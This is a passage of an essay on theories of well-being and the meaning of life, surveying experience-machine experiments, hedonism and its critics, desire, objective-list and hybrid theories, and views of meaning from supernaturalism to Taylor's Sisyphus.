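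Weijers wanted a case in which neither option was the status quo. He gave each first-year philosophy or marketing student one of seven scenarios, including Nozick's original (79 students) and one about a stranger called Boris (77 students). Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose reality or the machine for good, and will not remember choosing. The students had to say what would be best for Boris, ignoring his family, friends and society.

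In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) asked whether the machinery was putting people off. They compared the machine with a pill that produces pleasant experiences and a pill that improves how a person functions.

| Source | Choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's machine, or stay in reality | 16% |
| Weijers | Machine or reality, for Boris | 55% |
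| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or leave for a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay, or leave for a life quite unlike the present one | 59% |
| De Brigard | Stay, or leave to be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter the machine, or refuse | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take the experience pill, or refuse | 53% |

The Monaco result is the most surprising because half of the participants chose to stay in the machine. A rich artist's life in Monaco would be real and presumably very pleasant, so they had a reason to leave whether they cared about reality, pleasure or both. De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to abandon the life they have been experiencing, real or not, and that we should not treat their refusal of Nozick's machine as evidence that they value reality. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he defends the same view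 and adds that risk aversion may also affect the choice, and that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning in simulated experiences.

But not every attachment to one's present life is a bias. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that De Brigard's students would have had to give up all their relationships and start again. Someone who prefers a familiar family to a villa in Monaco is not obviously irrational, even if they know the family is simulated.

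The results for Boris are harder to dismiss, but several changes to Nozick's case produced them. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) breaks down the rise of about 40 percentage points between the two cases. Removing distracting details accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and dividing the stranger's past evenly between machine and reality for another 12. The even division, which was aimed most directly at status quo bias, therefore produced less than a third of the rise, although choosing for somebody else probably weakens that bias too.

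The experience pill is less relevant than it looks. Someone who takes it still sees the world as it is and deals with real people, so refusing it doesn't show a preference for reality. Comparing the pill with the machine does show how much people's choices depend on how the experiences are delivered.

We also can't conclude that the 55% who chose the machine for Boris are hedonists. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that Boris's life in the machine is far more enjoyable than his real one. People who think reality is good for Boris, but a lot of extra pleasure is better, would choose the machine too. This view would also explain why many more of De Brigard's students stayed when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco.

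45% of the students thought that a real life with much less pleasure would be better for Boris. If hedonism is true, all of them were wrong. The experiments undermine the near-unanimous verdict on Nozick's original case, but many people still reject hedonism once most of the obvious biases are removed.

### Three ways to explain the verdict away

Hedonists can argue that these people were still responding to something other than Boris's well-being. Perhaps they did not trust the machine. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's version gave reasons that contradicted the story, such as a worry that the machine might malfunction. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality misimagined the case in some such way, compared with 39% of other people. Bramble suggests asking instead whether someone who has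 already spent a lifetime in a machine that never failed had the best life for them. He thinks most people will still say no, and fear of a breakdown cannot explain that answer.

Moral duties may also affect people's answers. One of Weijers's students wrote, "I can't because I have responsibilities to others", which is Vera's reason and has nothing to do with her own good. Nozick tried to rule out this reason by supposing that everyone else can plug in too, but readers may not be able to set aside their duties to their children. In his later study, Weijers asked 140 Americans to imagine being offered a place in a machine, and 42% thought that accepting would be best for them. He asked another 101 people to imagine that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68% said they would accept.

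The second group had fewer duties to neglect, so the result fits the hedonist's explanation. But these people also had less reason to stay in real life. Without family or friends, it would be lonelier, which matters to a hedonist, and would contain fewer real relationships, which matters to many of hedonism's critics. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

The third reply is that people do judge the machine to be worse for the person inside, but would do so even if hedonism were true. Roger Crisp, a British philosopher and hedonist, suggests that evolution is responsible, because early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and those who valued accomplishment for its own sake became better hunters and won food and status. Matthew Silverstein thinks we learn to judge this way during our lives. Wanting to keep track of reality usually makes us happier, so the desire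 grows stronger, and we come to think that reality is good in itself.

Bramble replies that neither story explains how *my* wanting something leads me to judge that it is good for people in general. He also finds the first premise highly intuitive but doubts that he has the desires in question. Evolution can explain just as easily why we think pleasure is good, since animals that enjoyed food and hated injury left more offspring, so hedonists need a reason to trust one judgement and not the other. They could appeal to Sinhababu's claim that introspection reveals the goodness of pleasure directly, but then this reply to Nozick would depend on that argument.

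### Two lives that feel the same

Critics can avoid many of these problems by comparing two lives that contain the same experiences. Shelly Kagan gives an example similar to Nagel's betrayed man. A businessman is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are only pretending, and he never finds out. A second businessman has a life that feels the same throughout, but his beliefs are true. Hedonism implies that the two men are equally well off, but most people think that the deceived man is worse off.

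Neither man has to give up a familiar life, and there is no machine to distrust. The deceived man also gets no extra pleasure that could make up for the deception. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that in comparisons like this one, the real life does more good in the world, and we confuse this moral advantage with a benefit to the person living it. This is plausible when the real life includes scientific discoveries and the other only the experience of making them. It is less plausible for the businessmen, since we can suppose that both did equally useful work.

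Rowland tested a comparison of this kind by changing the Boris story so that Boris would be exactly as happy in reality as in the machine. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said that he should choose reality. The survey had no option for saying that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist would want to, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this a serious flaw. Still, people who thought the choice made no difference should have split roughly evenly between the two options. When Rowland asked for explanations, only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, and most described reality as mattering in itself.

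In *Deceived Businessman*, Weijers (2017) raises a subtler worry, the "freebie problem". Unless you are completely certain that only experiences matter, you should choose the undeceived life to be safe, because you lose nothing by it. Likewise, someone who believed that only truth, beauty and friendship were good for people would be foolish not to choose a happy life containing them over a miserable one. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask which life people would *choose*. It explains much less well the judgement that the deceived businessman *is* worse off, because someone who was only being cautious would say that he might be.

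Bramble defends hedonism by denying that a man's life could feel the same whether his family loved him or only pretended to. He argues that no family could fake love for years without being too patient, or not patient enough, or missing the moment when a joke was needed. The man's life would be less pleasant as a result, even if he never worked out why. Bramble thinks Nozick's machine may likewise be unable to supply the pleasures of love, because nobody in it loves you. But he accepts that a machine could supply them if it calculated everything you would have experienced in reality and fed you exactly that. He thinks plugging into this machine would make no difference to your well-being.

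The experience requirement implies this, and someone who already accepts it can consistently say the same about the two businessmen, so Nozick's machine does not refute their position. But it counts seriously against hedonism that so many people still judge the deceived life to be worse when the two lives are equally pleasant and any differences in familiarity and machinery have been removed.

### The philosophy of swine

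Mill reported another old complaint, that the view that life has no higher end than pleasure is "a doctrine worthy only of swine". Feldman's version concerns Porky, a man who spends all his time in a pigsty having sex with the pigs. He enjoys it enormously and never gets ill, lonely or bored, but he has no friends and knows nothing interesting. On the simple hedonic sum, Porky's life could be better than anyone else's if it lasted long enough. Suppose that Porky's net pleasure averages 1 unit an hour, while Colin's averages 5 over a life of eighty years. Porky's total would overtake Colin's after four hundred years.

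Bentham thought that the pleasure of push-pin, a children's game, was worth as much as an equal pleasure from poetry. Mill thought instead that "higher" pleasures, such as those of thought and art, are better in kind than the bodily pleasures we share with pigs, and that people who have experienced both agree. He said that anyone who disagreed lacked either experience of the higher pleasures or the capacity for them, which makes his claim about experienced judges very hard to test.

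Even if the judges agree, Mill faces a dilemma. If higher pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, then quality reduces to quantity and Bentham was right. If they are better without being more pleasant, then an hour of poetry is better than an equally pleasant hour of push-pin because of something else, such as its use of the intellect. Many critics conclude that Mill tacitly relies on a second value besides pleasure.

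Mill could answer that the difference is in how the pleasures feel, so a life's value still depends only on its pleasures and pains. That makes him a hedonist on Bramble's definition. But pleasantness alone no longer explains why pleasures are good, and that explanation was a large part of hedonism's appeal. Mill's view then looks closer to experientialism, which also values experiences for reasons other than their pleasantness. Kraut (2024) argues that Plato and Aristotle could have accepted such a view, since they placed the experience of being a good human being in a higher order of value than an oyster's pleasure in feeding. If there are such orders, perhaps no number of years in the pigsty could equal the value of an ordinary human life.

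Bramble tries to answer the objection without ranking pleasures by kind. He suggests that bodily pleasures are easy to notice, because they come on suddenly and in a particular part of the body, but are not especially pleasant. The pleasures of love and learning build up slowly and spread through all of one's experience, so they may be much greater than we notice. Choi, in *Avoiding the Swine*, objects that people often want sex and drugs more than they want slower pleasures, which is odd if we want pleasures because of how good they feel. Choi's objection assumes that the more we enjoy something, the more we want it. That may be false, because the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on hedonism describes experiments suggesting that wanting food and liking it are distinct processes in the brains of rats.

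Even if Porky's pleasures are weaker than they look, he would still overtake Colin if he lived long enough. To rule this out, Bramble also needs his claim about repeated pleasures. A hedonist could instead accept the result. Heathwood suggests that Porky's life strikes us as bad because it lacks dignity, virtue and achievement, and that we confuse these failings with low well-being. That may be right about an ordinary lifespan, but it is harder to believe that Porky eventually becomes better off than everyone else just by living longer.

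### Pleasure in another's suffering

Unlike Porky, some people enjoy others' misery. Suppose a prison guard gets as much pleasure from tormenting a prisoner as Colin gets from crosswords. Nelson (2020), in *A Defense of Basic Prudential Hedonism*, defends a theory on which all pleasure is good for the person who has it, "without exception". On this theory, the cruelty benefits the guard as much as the crosswords benefit Colin.

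A prudential hedonist can accept this without approving of the guard. As with the contented villains Ross imagined, the fact that the guard is doing well may be part of what is wrong. Ordinary attitudes to punishment support this reply. People who are angry with the guard want his enjoyment to stop, both for the prisoner's sake and because the guard doesn't deserve it, and it would be strange to resent his enjoyment if it did him no good.

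This case is harder for axiological hedonists, because they think the guard's pleasure makes the world better in one respect. Imagine that the prisoner suffers 100 units of pain while a thousand spectators each enjoy 1 unit of pleasure. The net total is 900 units of pleasure, so on their view the spectacle is better than an empty arena. They can reply that people who enjoy cruelty are likely to cause more suffering later, but the spectacle still seems worse than an empty arena even if these spectators never hurt anyone.

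Feldman describes a form of hedonism that avoids this result by adjusting each pleasure's value according to whether its object deserves to be enjoyed. The prisoner's agony does not, so the guard's pleasure could count for little or nothing. However, a second guard might mistake an actor's performance for real torture and feel exactly as the first guard does. If the adjustment depends on what is really happening, the two guards could differ in well-being despite having the same experiences, and the experience requirement would be false. Feldman's "truth-adjusted" hedonism, which gives less weight to pleasures based on false beliefs, has the same consequence for the two businessmen. Both adjustments bring the theory closer to common opinion, but only by letting desert or truth help determine how good a life is for the person living it.

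## What else could make a life go well for the person living it?

The undeceived businessman seems better off than the deceived one, although their lives feel the same. If he is, something besides pleasure is good for him. It may be getting what he wants, since he wants to be loved and not just to believe he is. Or love may be good for people whether or not they want it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) sorted theories of well-being into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories, and most philosophers still use his division.

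One case helps to tell hedonism's rivals apart. Ruth is a mathematician who spends forty years trying to prove a theorem that has no practical use. She wants to prove it more than anything else, but she never enjoys the work, and when she finally succeeds she doesn't feel much. Naomi's life feels exactly like Ruth's, but her proof contains an error that nobody ever finds. Neither woman's work benefits anyone else. If success benefits Ruth, she is better off than Naomi.

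### Getting what you want

On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. She gets what she wants if it happens, even if she doesn't feel satisfied or never finds out. Ruth's proof is therefore good for her even though it gives her no pleasure.

According to desire theories, what is good for people depends on what they want. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confused and euphoric, an example that Parfit takes from the philosopher James Griffin. If only pleasure and pain count, Freud made his last days worse for himself. A desire theorist can say that they went better because they went as he preferred. Desire theories also explain what is missing in the experience machine, where someone who wants to write a great novel never writes one. But the dominance of desire theories doesn't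 show that they are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they became dominant because economists found feelings hard to measure and could observe choices instead.

People sometimes want things out of ignorance. The same entry describes an orphan, trained as a monk from an early age, who can stay or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what life outside is like, so he wants to stay, even though he might do better outside. Many desire theorists therefore replace *actual* desires with *informed* ones, the desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts other than facts about value. But suppose the orphan would want to be a gardener if he knew more, yet never comes to want it. Making him a gardener would then give him nothing he wants. Anyone who still thinks becoming a gardener would benefit him has moved to an objective-list theory.

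Being informed doesn't rule out strange desires either. John Rawls imagined someone who wants above all to count blades of grass. In one version she is a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows exactly what else she could do. An informed-desire theorist has to say that counting grass is best for her, and that if she wants to do it as much as Ruth wants her proof, it benefits her as much as the proof benefits Ruth. Some accept this, provided that she doesn't have a neurosis. Parfit rejects the reply that real people's informed desires are never so odd, on the grounds that a theory that gives the wrong answer in an imaginary case is still wrong.

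Other desires have too little to do with a person's own life for their fulfilment to improve it. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has an apparently fatal disease, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. Much later, when Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger does recover. If fulfilling any desire makes a person's life better, the recovery improves Parfit's life, which he finds implausible. He suggests counting only desires about one's own life, a view he calls the Success Theory. On this view, an exile who merely wants his children to do well is no worse off if one of them dies in an avalanche without his knowing. But if he wanted to be a good parent, and their lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, he is worse off, even if he never hears about it or has already died.

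Ruth's desire passes this test because she wanted to prove the theorem herself. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, objects that the test excludes too many desires. Many fans want their team to win as strongly as they want most things in their own lives, and a win seems good for those fans. Heathwood thinks the problem still has no generally accepted solution.

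Desire theorists also have to decide how to add desires up. Parfit imagines injecting you with a drug that gives no pleasure but makes you wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, which you can always satisfy. If we simply total the fulfilled desires, you would be much better off as an addict. Parfit concludes that we should count only *global* desires, those about one's life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. These include your wish not to be an addict but not your morning cravings. Heathwood replies that if you strongly wanted the injection while you were having it, you would presumably enjoy it. The habit would then be much like looking forward to coffee, and calling it an addiction makes it sound worse than it is.

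### Desires shrunk by hardship

People often learn to want only what they can get. A woman whose family kept her out of school, and who has rarely had enough to eat, may come to want nothing more than a full meal and a quiet evening. Philosophers call desires like hers *adaptive preferences*. If she gets what she wants, a theory based on her actual desires seems to imply that she is doing well. The economist Amartya Sen made this objection, and hedonists face a version of it too, since she may also be content.

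A desire theorist can answer by comparing this woman's life with the one she missed. Parfit argues that we should judge each possible life by the desires the person would have in it. With an education and enough food, she would probably have had many more strong desires and fulfilled many of them. Her hardship harmed her by depriving her of that life, even though she does not want it now.

Parfit's approach has a consequence that is hard to accept. Heathwood imagines a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them all. You would fulfil far more of your desires in the new life than in your present one. On Parfit's approach, the new life would be better for you. Heathwood accepts this, but says he would refuse the offer and does not think refusing is irrational. Similarly, Happier Lives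 Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) describes an objection to theories that count only global desires: people could make their lives go as well as possible by choosing desires that are trivially easy to fulfil, such as the desire to have hair.

A more general objection is that desire theories get the explanation backwards. As Aristotle observed, we want things because we think them good. Ruth wanted the proof because she thought it worth having, and would have been puzzled to hear that it was worth having only because she wanted it. The objection is less convincing about matters of taste, since people can want coffee without believing that it is independently valuable.

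### Lists of good things

If some things are worth wanting, perhaps we can list them. The Australian legal philosopher John Finnis gave one list in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), Parfit suggested what another might include, and Fletcher proposed a third in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013).

| Philosopher | What is good for people |
|---|---|
| Finnis | life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness, religion |
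| Parfit | moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, having children and being a good parent, knowledge, awareness of true beauty |
| Fletcher | achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect, virtue |

Only Fletcher's list includes pleasure, and it leaves out knowledge, which the other two include. Ruth gains on all three lists, though Fletcher would credit her with an achievement and Finnis with knowledge.

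The best argument for a list is that it can match what we already believe about good lives. On such a view, love can be good for the businessman, and counting grass can be no good for anyone. When parents say what they hope for their children, they usually mention several things, and they do not seem to mean several ways of getting one thing.

But a theory that we can adjust to fit any set of beliefs may seem arbitrary. As the Happier Lives Institute puts the objection, if the items share a feature that makes them good, that feature should replace the list, and if they don't, it is unclear why these items are on it and not others. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the American philosopher William Frankena's list of things that are good in themselves, which also includes power, adventure and a good reputation. Frankena was listing what has value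 in general, not what is good for people, but it is hard to name a principle that would keep self-respect on Fletcher's list and exclude these three.

Fletcher replies that hedonism is itself a list with one item. He distinguishes *enumerative* theories, which state what is good for people, from *explanatory* theories, which state why it is good for them. The Ten Commandments enumerate wrong actions, while the theory that actions are wrong because God forbids them explains why they are wrong. The hedonist claim that only pleasure is good for us is enumerative. Some hedonists say that nothing further explains why pleasure is good for us, and a list theorist can say the same about friendship.

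This reply shows that hedonists cannot object to a good just because it is unexplained. Hedonism is still simpler, because it needs one fundamental fact where Fletcher needs six. He also doesn't say how much each good matters compared with the others, so two people could accept his whole list and still disagree about whether to give up a friendship for an achievement. A hedonist can reasonably ask for a good reason to add each extra item. The case of the deceived businessman provides one for friendship, and Ruth's case may provide one for achievement.

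### Developing human capacities

Perfectionists try to explain what unifies the list. They hold that a good human life consists in developing and exercising the capacities that belong to human nature. Aristotle argued that reasoning is the characteristic activity of human beings and that their good is to reason well, which for him meant in accordance with the virtues. In *Perfectionism* (1993), the philosopher Thomas Hurka includes physical capacities as well as theoretical and practical reason. On his account, knowledge belongs on the list because it develops theoretical reason, and achievement because it develops practical reason.

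Why should human nature set the standard? The British philosopher Philippa Foot compared people with cacti, saying that what is good for a cactus is whatever makes it a flourishing cactus. But being a good example of one's kind may differ from having a life that is good for oneself. We could agree that a virtuous person is an excellent example of a human being and still deny that her virtue is best for *her*. This objection may not trouble Hurka, who has revived Moore's doubts about the idea of "good for", but it matters to anyone who wants a theory of well-being. In *Well-Being and Virtue*, Haybron also doubts that perfectionism about well-being can be defended.

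Human beings are also naturally capable of deceit and cruelty. A perfectionist who counts only the admirable capacities needs some other standard to select them, and that standard, rather than human nature, would explain why developing them is good for someone. And a headache is bad for someone even if it does not interfere with any capacity.

In reply, perfectionists can appeal to Nagel's example of a brain injury that reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant. This is a terrible misfortune for him, though an infant with the same abilities is not unfortunate. Perfectionists can say that he has lost what an adult human life normally contains. But a desire theorist can explain the misfortune by what he used to want, and a hedonist by the pleasures he will miss, so we don't need a standard drawn from human nature to explain it.

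### Goods that leave people cold

Suppose a teacher drills Colin in organic chemistry, which bores him and which he never comes to care about. If knowledge is good for people regardless of their attitudes, the lessons make him better off. Many people find this hard to accept. The American philosopher Peter Railton argued in 1986 that nothing is good in itself for someone unless it is linked to things that appeal to him, or that would appeal to him if he were thinking rationally and knew what they were like. A simple desire theory satisfies this requirement, known as the resonance constraint, because on that theory nothing benefits people unless they want it, but an objective-list theorist has to explain why Colin's indifference doesn't matter.

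One answer is to list only goods that already involve caring about something. Colin can't have a friend to whom he is wholly indifferent, so if friendship is good for him, it is a good that involves his caring about someone. Happiness also involves caring about something, but knowledge doesn't have to, so this answer helps Fletcher's list more than the others. It may not satisfy everyone, because, as Woodard points out in *Hybrid Theories*, a person could be happy without valuing happiness.

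Fletcher also argues that hedonists violate a strict version of the constraint. An ascetic may avoid pleasure because he fears it will corrupt his soul. If he feels some anyway, a hedonist will say it is good for him, even though he does not want it. Colin's case still seems worse, because the ascetic's pleasure at least feels good to him, whereas nothing about organic chemistry appeals to Colin.

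Critics sometimes add that lists are elitist. This objection confuses what is good for people with what others may do about it. Someone can believe both that chemistry would benefit Colin and that nobody has the right to make him study it.

### Enjoying what is worth enjoying

*Hybrid theories* combine an objective good with a response to it. For Shelly Kagan, people are well off if and only if their lives contain objective goods and they take pleasure in them. Susan Wolf's theory of meaning in life has a similar structure. Parfit suggested the idea in response to an argument some hedonists make. They imagine knowledge or beauty without enjoyment, judge that it would be worthless, and conclude that only the enjoyment was valuable. Parfit replied that a whole may be worth more than the sum of its parts. Perhaps knowledge without enjoyment and enjoyment without a worthwhile object each have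 little or no value, but enjoying knowledge has a great deal.

Kagan's theory gives the right answer about Colin's chemistry, since he does not enjoy it, and about the grass-counter, since counting grass is not worth enjoying. But it seems to give trivial pleasures too little value. The philosopher Brad Hooker imagines Ajay, who discovers a drink to savour every night before bed. Surely this makes Ajay's life a little better, though the drink is not especially worthwhile. Kagan suggests that in sensory pleasure we may always be enjoying the goodness of our own bodies, and the American philosopher Robert Adams says that physical pleasure is normally an enjoyment of healthy life, which he considers excellent. Neither suggestion applies to a man who enjoys counting grains of sand.

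A better response is to stop requiring both elements. Woodard argues that a hybrid theory needs only to make the contribution of one element depend on the other. In *Reviving Hedonism*, Fanciullo (2020) describes "objective hedonism", on which all enjoyment is good for us, but how good the enjoyment is depends partly on the worth of what we enjoy. Simple formulas show the difference. Let E be how much someone enjoys a thing, and G how good the thing is, with neither below zero.

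| What the theory requires | Benefit | Ajay's drink (E = 2, G = 0) | Unenjoyed proof (E = 0, G = 3) | Enjoyed proof (E = 2, G = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment and worth | E × G | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Enjoyment only | E × (1 + G) | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Neither | E + G + E × G | 2 | 3 | 11 |

The numbers are only illustrative, but all three formulas make an enjoyed proof the best of the options. The last two also count Ajay's drink as somewhat good for him. Much depends on how much weight a formula gives to worth. In an example of Heathwood's, a friend would be ecstatic at a Madonna concert but would only mildly enjoy hearing Miles Davis. If we gave enough weight to the quality of the music, sending her to hear Miles Davis would be the bigger favour. A plausible hybrid theory has to give her enjoyment more weight than that.

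### Hedonic subjectivism

Pallies (2025), in *Hedonic Subjectivism*, holds that something is good for a person if she is disposed to take pleasure in it, and bad for her if she is disposed to take displeasure in it. Pallies imagines three violinists who play at a party, so absorbed that they never learn whether the guests are listening. Newbie does not expect an audience but would be delighted to have one. Diva takes an audience for granted and would hate to be ignored. Paycheck cares only about the fee. Pallies thinks that being listened to is very good for Newbie and makes little difference to the others, while being ignored is very bad for Diva. Newbie and Diva both prefer to have the guests' attention, so the preference alone cannot explain the difference between them.

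On this view, the guests' attention is itself good for Newbie, in addition to any pleasure it causes, so the view is not hedonism. Pallies can therefore say that people in the experience machine miss out on the things they seem to be enjoying. But his view has trouble with the same cases as other desire-like theories, since people can take pleasure in counting grass or in the thought of a stranger's recovery.

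Ruth raises a more specific difficulty. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", conscious beings who feel no pleasure or displeasure but still pursue science and want to help others. Chalmers thinks that they value these goals and, if so, success may be good for them. Pallies doubts that they really care about anything. He compares them to Eva, who walks to work through a park because her parents taught her that it was better than walking through the city. She values the walks and believes that they are good for her, but they give her no pleasure. Pallies argues that she would lose no well-being if she gradually lost these attitudes. That seems right about Eva, but it is harder to believe about someone who has spent forty years on a proof. Pallies can accept this reaction, because he is describing only how people's attitudes make things good for them, and he allows that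 achievement may be good for them in another way.

### The joyless mathematician

The theories disagree about whether Ruth's success did her any good.

| Theory | Is Ruth better off than Naomi? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No | Their lives feel the same |
| Desire theory | Yes | Ruth got what she most wanted |
| Objective list with achievement or knowledge | Yes | Only Ruth proved the theorem |
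| Perfectionism | Yes, perhaps slightly | Both used their minds equally, but only Ruth has the proof |
| Kagan's hybrid | No | Ruth did not enjoy her success |
| Objective hedonism | No | There is no enjoyment for the proof's worth to improve |
| Hedonic subjectivism | Only if achievement is good for people whatever their attitudes | Ruth was not disposed to take pleasure in the proof |

Some of these verdicts depend on what counts as caring about something. Heathwood counts only desires for things that the person finds appealing and is at least somewhat enthusiastic about, so if Ruth was merely driven to finish, he could deny that she benefited. Hybrid theorists also disagree with one another. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that well-being consists mainly in successfully pursuing worthwhile goals, which Ruth did. Parfit's proposal could support either verdict, because he writes that knowledge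 without any pleasure has no value, but also that what is good for people is to be engaged in such activities while strongly wanting to be.

A colleague who loved the work and proved the same theorem would clearly have had a better life than Ruth. It is less clear that Ruth's life was better for her than Naomi's was for Naomi. Kagan distinguishes how well a person's life is going from how well off she is, so he could say that success improved Ruth's life without making her better off. We may also be confusing admiration for Ruth with the belief that her life went well for her.

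The philosopher Stephen Darwall suggests that something is good for a person if those who care about her ought to want it for her sake. A friend who knew what Ruth had given up over the forty years would probably hope, for Ruth's sake, that the proof was correct, even if nobody would ever discover a mistake. If that hope is reasonable, success can benefit someone who gets no pleasure from it, and hedonism is false. But the friend would have much more reason to hope that Ruth enjoyed her work.

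## What makes a life meaningful?

Ruth's friend might also hope that the proof was correct, so that Ruth's forty years of work were not wasted. This hope is about the meaning of Ruth's life, and it may differ from the hope that her life went well for her.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three things people mean by "meaning". One is purpose, as when a child says she didn't mean to spill the milk. Another is significance, as when a grandmother's necklace means a great deal to its owner. The third is making sense, which usually involves seeing how something fits into a larger whole. Someone who comes home to a ransacked house and asks "What is the meaning of this?" wants an explanation. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought people who call their lives meaningless are often complaining that they can't follow their own story, because it no longer seems to be heading anywhere.

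A life can have some of these without the others. A man who spends his life winding an enormous ball of string has a purpose, and his story is easy to follow, but it is hard to see why any of it matters. Metz therefore gives no single definition of meaning. In his view, theories of meaning all address the same overlapping questions, such as which ends are worth pursuing besides one's own pleasure, how people can rise above their animal nature, and what in a life deserves great admiration.

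### Meaning without happiness

Metz argues that meaning differs from happiness by pointing to cases of "meaningful misery". A daughter may give up everything she enjoys to look after a sick parent, and a dissident may lose all peace of mind in a struggle against injustice. People can also be happy when their lives lack meaning. A cult member might be delighted to serve a leader she wrongly believes is divine.

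Metz also argues that pleasure and meaning differ in several ways, which Kershnar summarises in *Thad Metz's Fundamentality Theory of Meaning in Life*. On Metz's view, pleasure is a matter of sensation, while meaning is mostly a matter of action. Pleasure can come entirely by luck, unlike meaning. We want pleasures to continue, whereas we admire meaningful lives. Events after a person's death can add meaning to her life but not pleasure.

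This last difference could settle the dispute about van Gogh, because his later fame may have made his life more meaningful without making it better for him. Kershnar asks when van Gogh's life gained this extra meaning. If the future was open while he was alive, it was not yet true that people would love his paintings, and after he died he no longer existed, so his life could not gain meaning. Defenders of posthumous harm face the same puzzle about Zed's burial.

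These contrasts are good evidence that "meaningful" is not another word for "happy", but weaker evidence that meaning is good for its own sake. Fame differs from pleasure in several of the same ways, and it is doubtful that fame is worth having for its own sake.

### God and the soul

*Supernaturalism* is the view that meaning depends on God or an immortal soul. In its most influential version, people's lives are meaningful to the extent that they fulfil a purpose God has given them. A purpose given by just any maker would not be enough, so supporters usually add that only God could be the source of a morality that binds everyone, or of objective value in general. Critics reply that supernaturalists would need to refute all of the many secular accounts of objective value.

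Robert Nozick developed a different argument. Suppose a man's life gets its meaning from his marriage, the marriage from his wife's importance, and her importance from her work. Each of these is limited, so we can always ask what gives it meaning. On this argument, only something unlimited, with nothing beyond it, could end the series. Nozick later saw that the series could also end with something that is valuable in itself without being meaningful, such as something beautiful.

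Arguments that a meaningful life requires a soul often appeal to permanence. Leo Tolstoy thought that nothing is worth doing unless it makes a lasting difference, and that making such a difference requires immortality. But relieving a child's pain seems worthwhile even if the child and the person who helps her will both die and be forgotten.

The main objection to supernaturalism is that some lives seem meaningful whether or not God exists. Even if there is no God and Albert Einstein had no soul, he still discovered how space and time behave. An *extreme* supernaturalist has to say that his life was then as meaningless as one spent winding string. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even religious philosophers have lately found it hard to deny that such lives have some meaning.

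Metz adds an argument about what we know:

1. We know that some lives are meaningful.
2. If we also knew that meaning requires God or a soul, we could infer that God or a soul exists.
3. We do not know that either exists.
4. So we do not know that meaning requires God or a soul.

The argument works against people who are certain that Einstein's life was meaningful and agnostic about God. People who think they know that God exists will reject the third premise. Even if the argument succeeds, supernaturalism could be true without our knowing it.

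Most supernaturalists now hold the *moderate* view that lives can have some meaning without God but would have much more with God. Richard Swinburne, for example, thinks playing a part in God's plan would give a life cosmic significance. Metz replies that if pleasing God would add a great deal of meaning, displeasing God would presumably take away as much. Others worry that nobody could have privacy from an all-knowing God. Moderate supernaturalists must also explain the meaning that Einstein's life would have had in a world without God.

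### Sisyphus and his stones

Subjectivists explain that meaning by the person's own attitudes. The American philosopher Richard Taylor reached a view of this kind in *The Meaning of Life*, a chapter of his book *Good and Evil*. He looked for a perfect example of a meaningless existence and found it in the Greek myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill for ever. Each time he gets it to the top, it rolls back down. Taylor argues that this existence is meaningless because nothing comes of it. The pain and effort aren't the reason, since carrying a pebble up the hill for ever would be just as pointless. If the stones stayed at the top and became part of a beautiful and lasting temple, the work would have a point.

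Taylor then imagines that the stones still roll back down, but the gods put a substance in Sisyphus's veins that makes him want, more than anything, to roll stones. Sisyphus now gets exactly what he wants, and will go on getting it for ever. At first Taylor denies that this adds any meaning, but by the end he thinks it gives Sisyphus a better kind of meaning than the temple could. Once the temple was finished, Sisyphus could only look at it for eternity, which Taylor calls "infinite boredom".

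Richard Taylor thinks our lives resemble Sisyphus's. In some caves in New Zealand, glowing larvae spend months trapping insects, then turn into winged adults that cannot eat. The adults mate, lay eggs and die within a day or two, and the new larvae repeat the cycle. People raise children who will raise children, and most of what they build ends up as ruins. Taylor thinks that if anything gives all this meaning, it is that we want to do it.

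Taylor's comparison is unfair, because one Sisyphus has endless work that he wants to do and the other has finished his. Suppose instead that both want to do the work and neither ever runs out of stones. One builds temple after temple, and they all stand, while the other's stones always roll back. If wanting to do the work were all that mattered, their lives would be equally meaningful, but surely the builder's is more meaningful.

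Unlike someone in the experience machine, Sisyphus isn't deceived, since the hill and the stones are real and he knows that the stones roll back. If his life still lacks something, contact with reality isn't enough to supply it. Albert Camus thought that the tragedy of the myth lay in Sisyphus's awareness of his fate (Lander University, *The Reading Selection from Le Mythe de Sisyphe*). Taylor's substance removes that tragedy but gives Sisyphus no better reason to roll stones.

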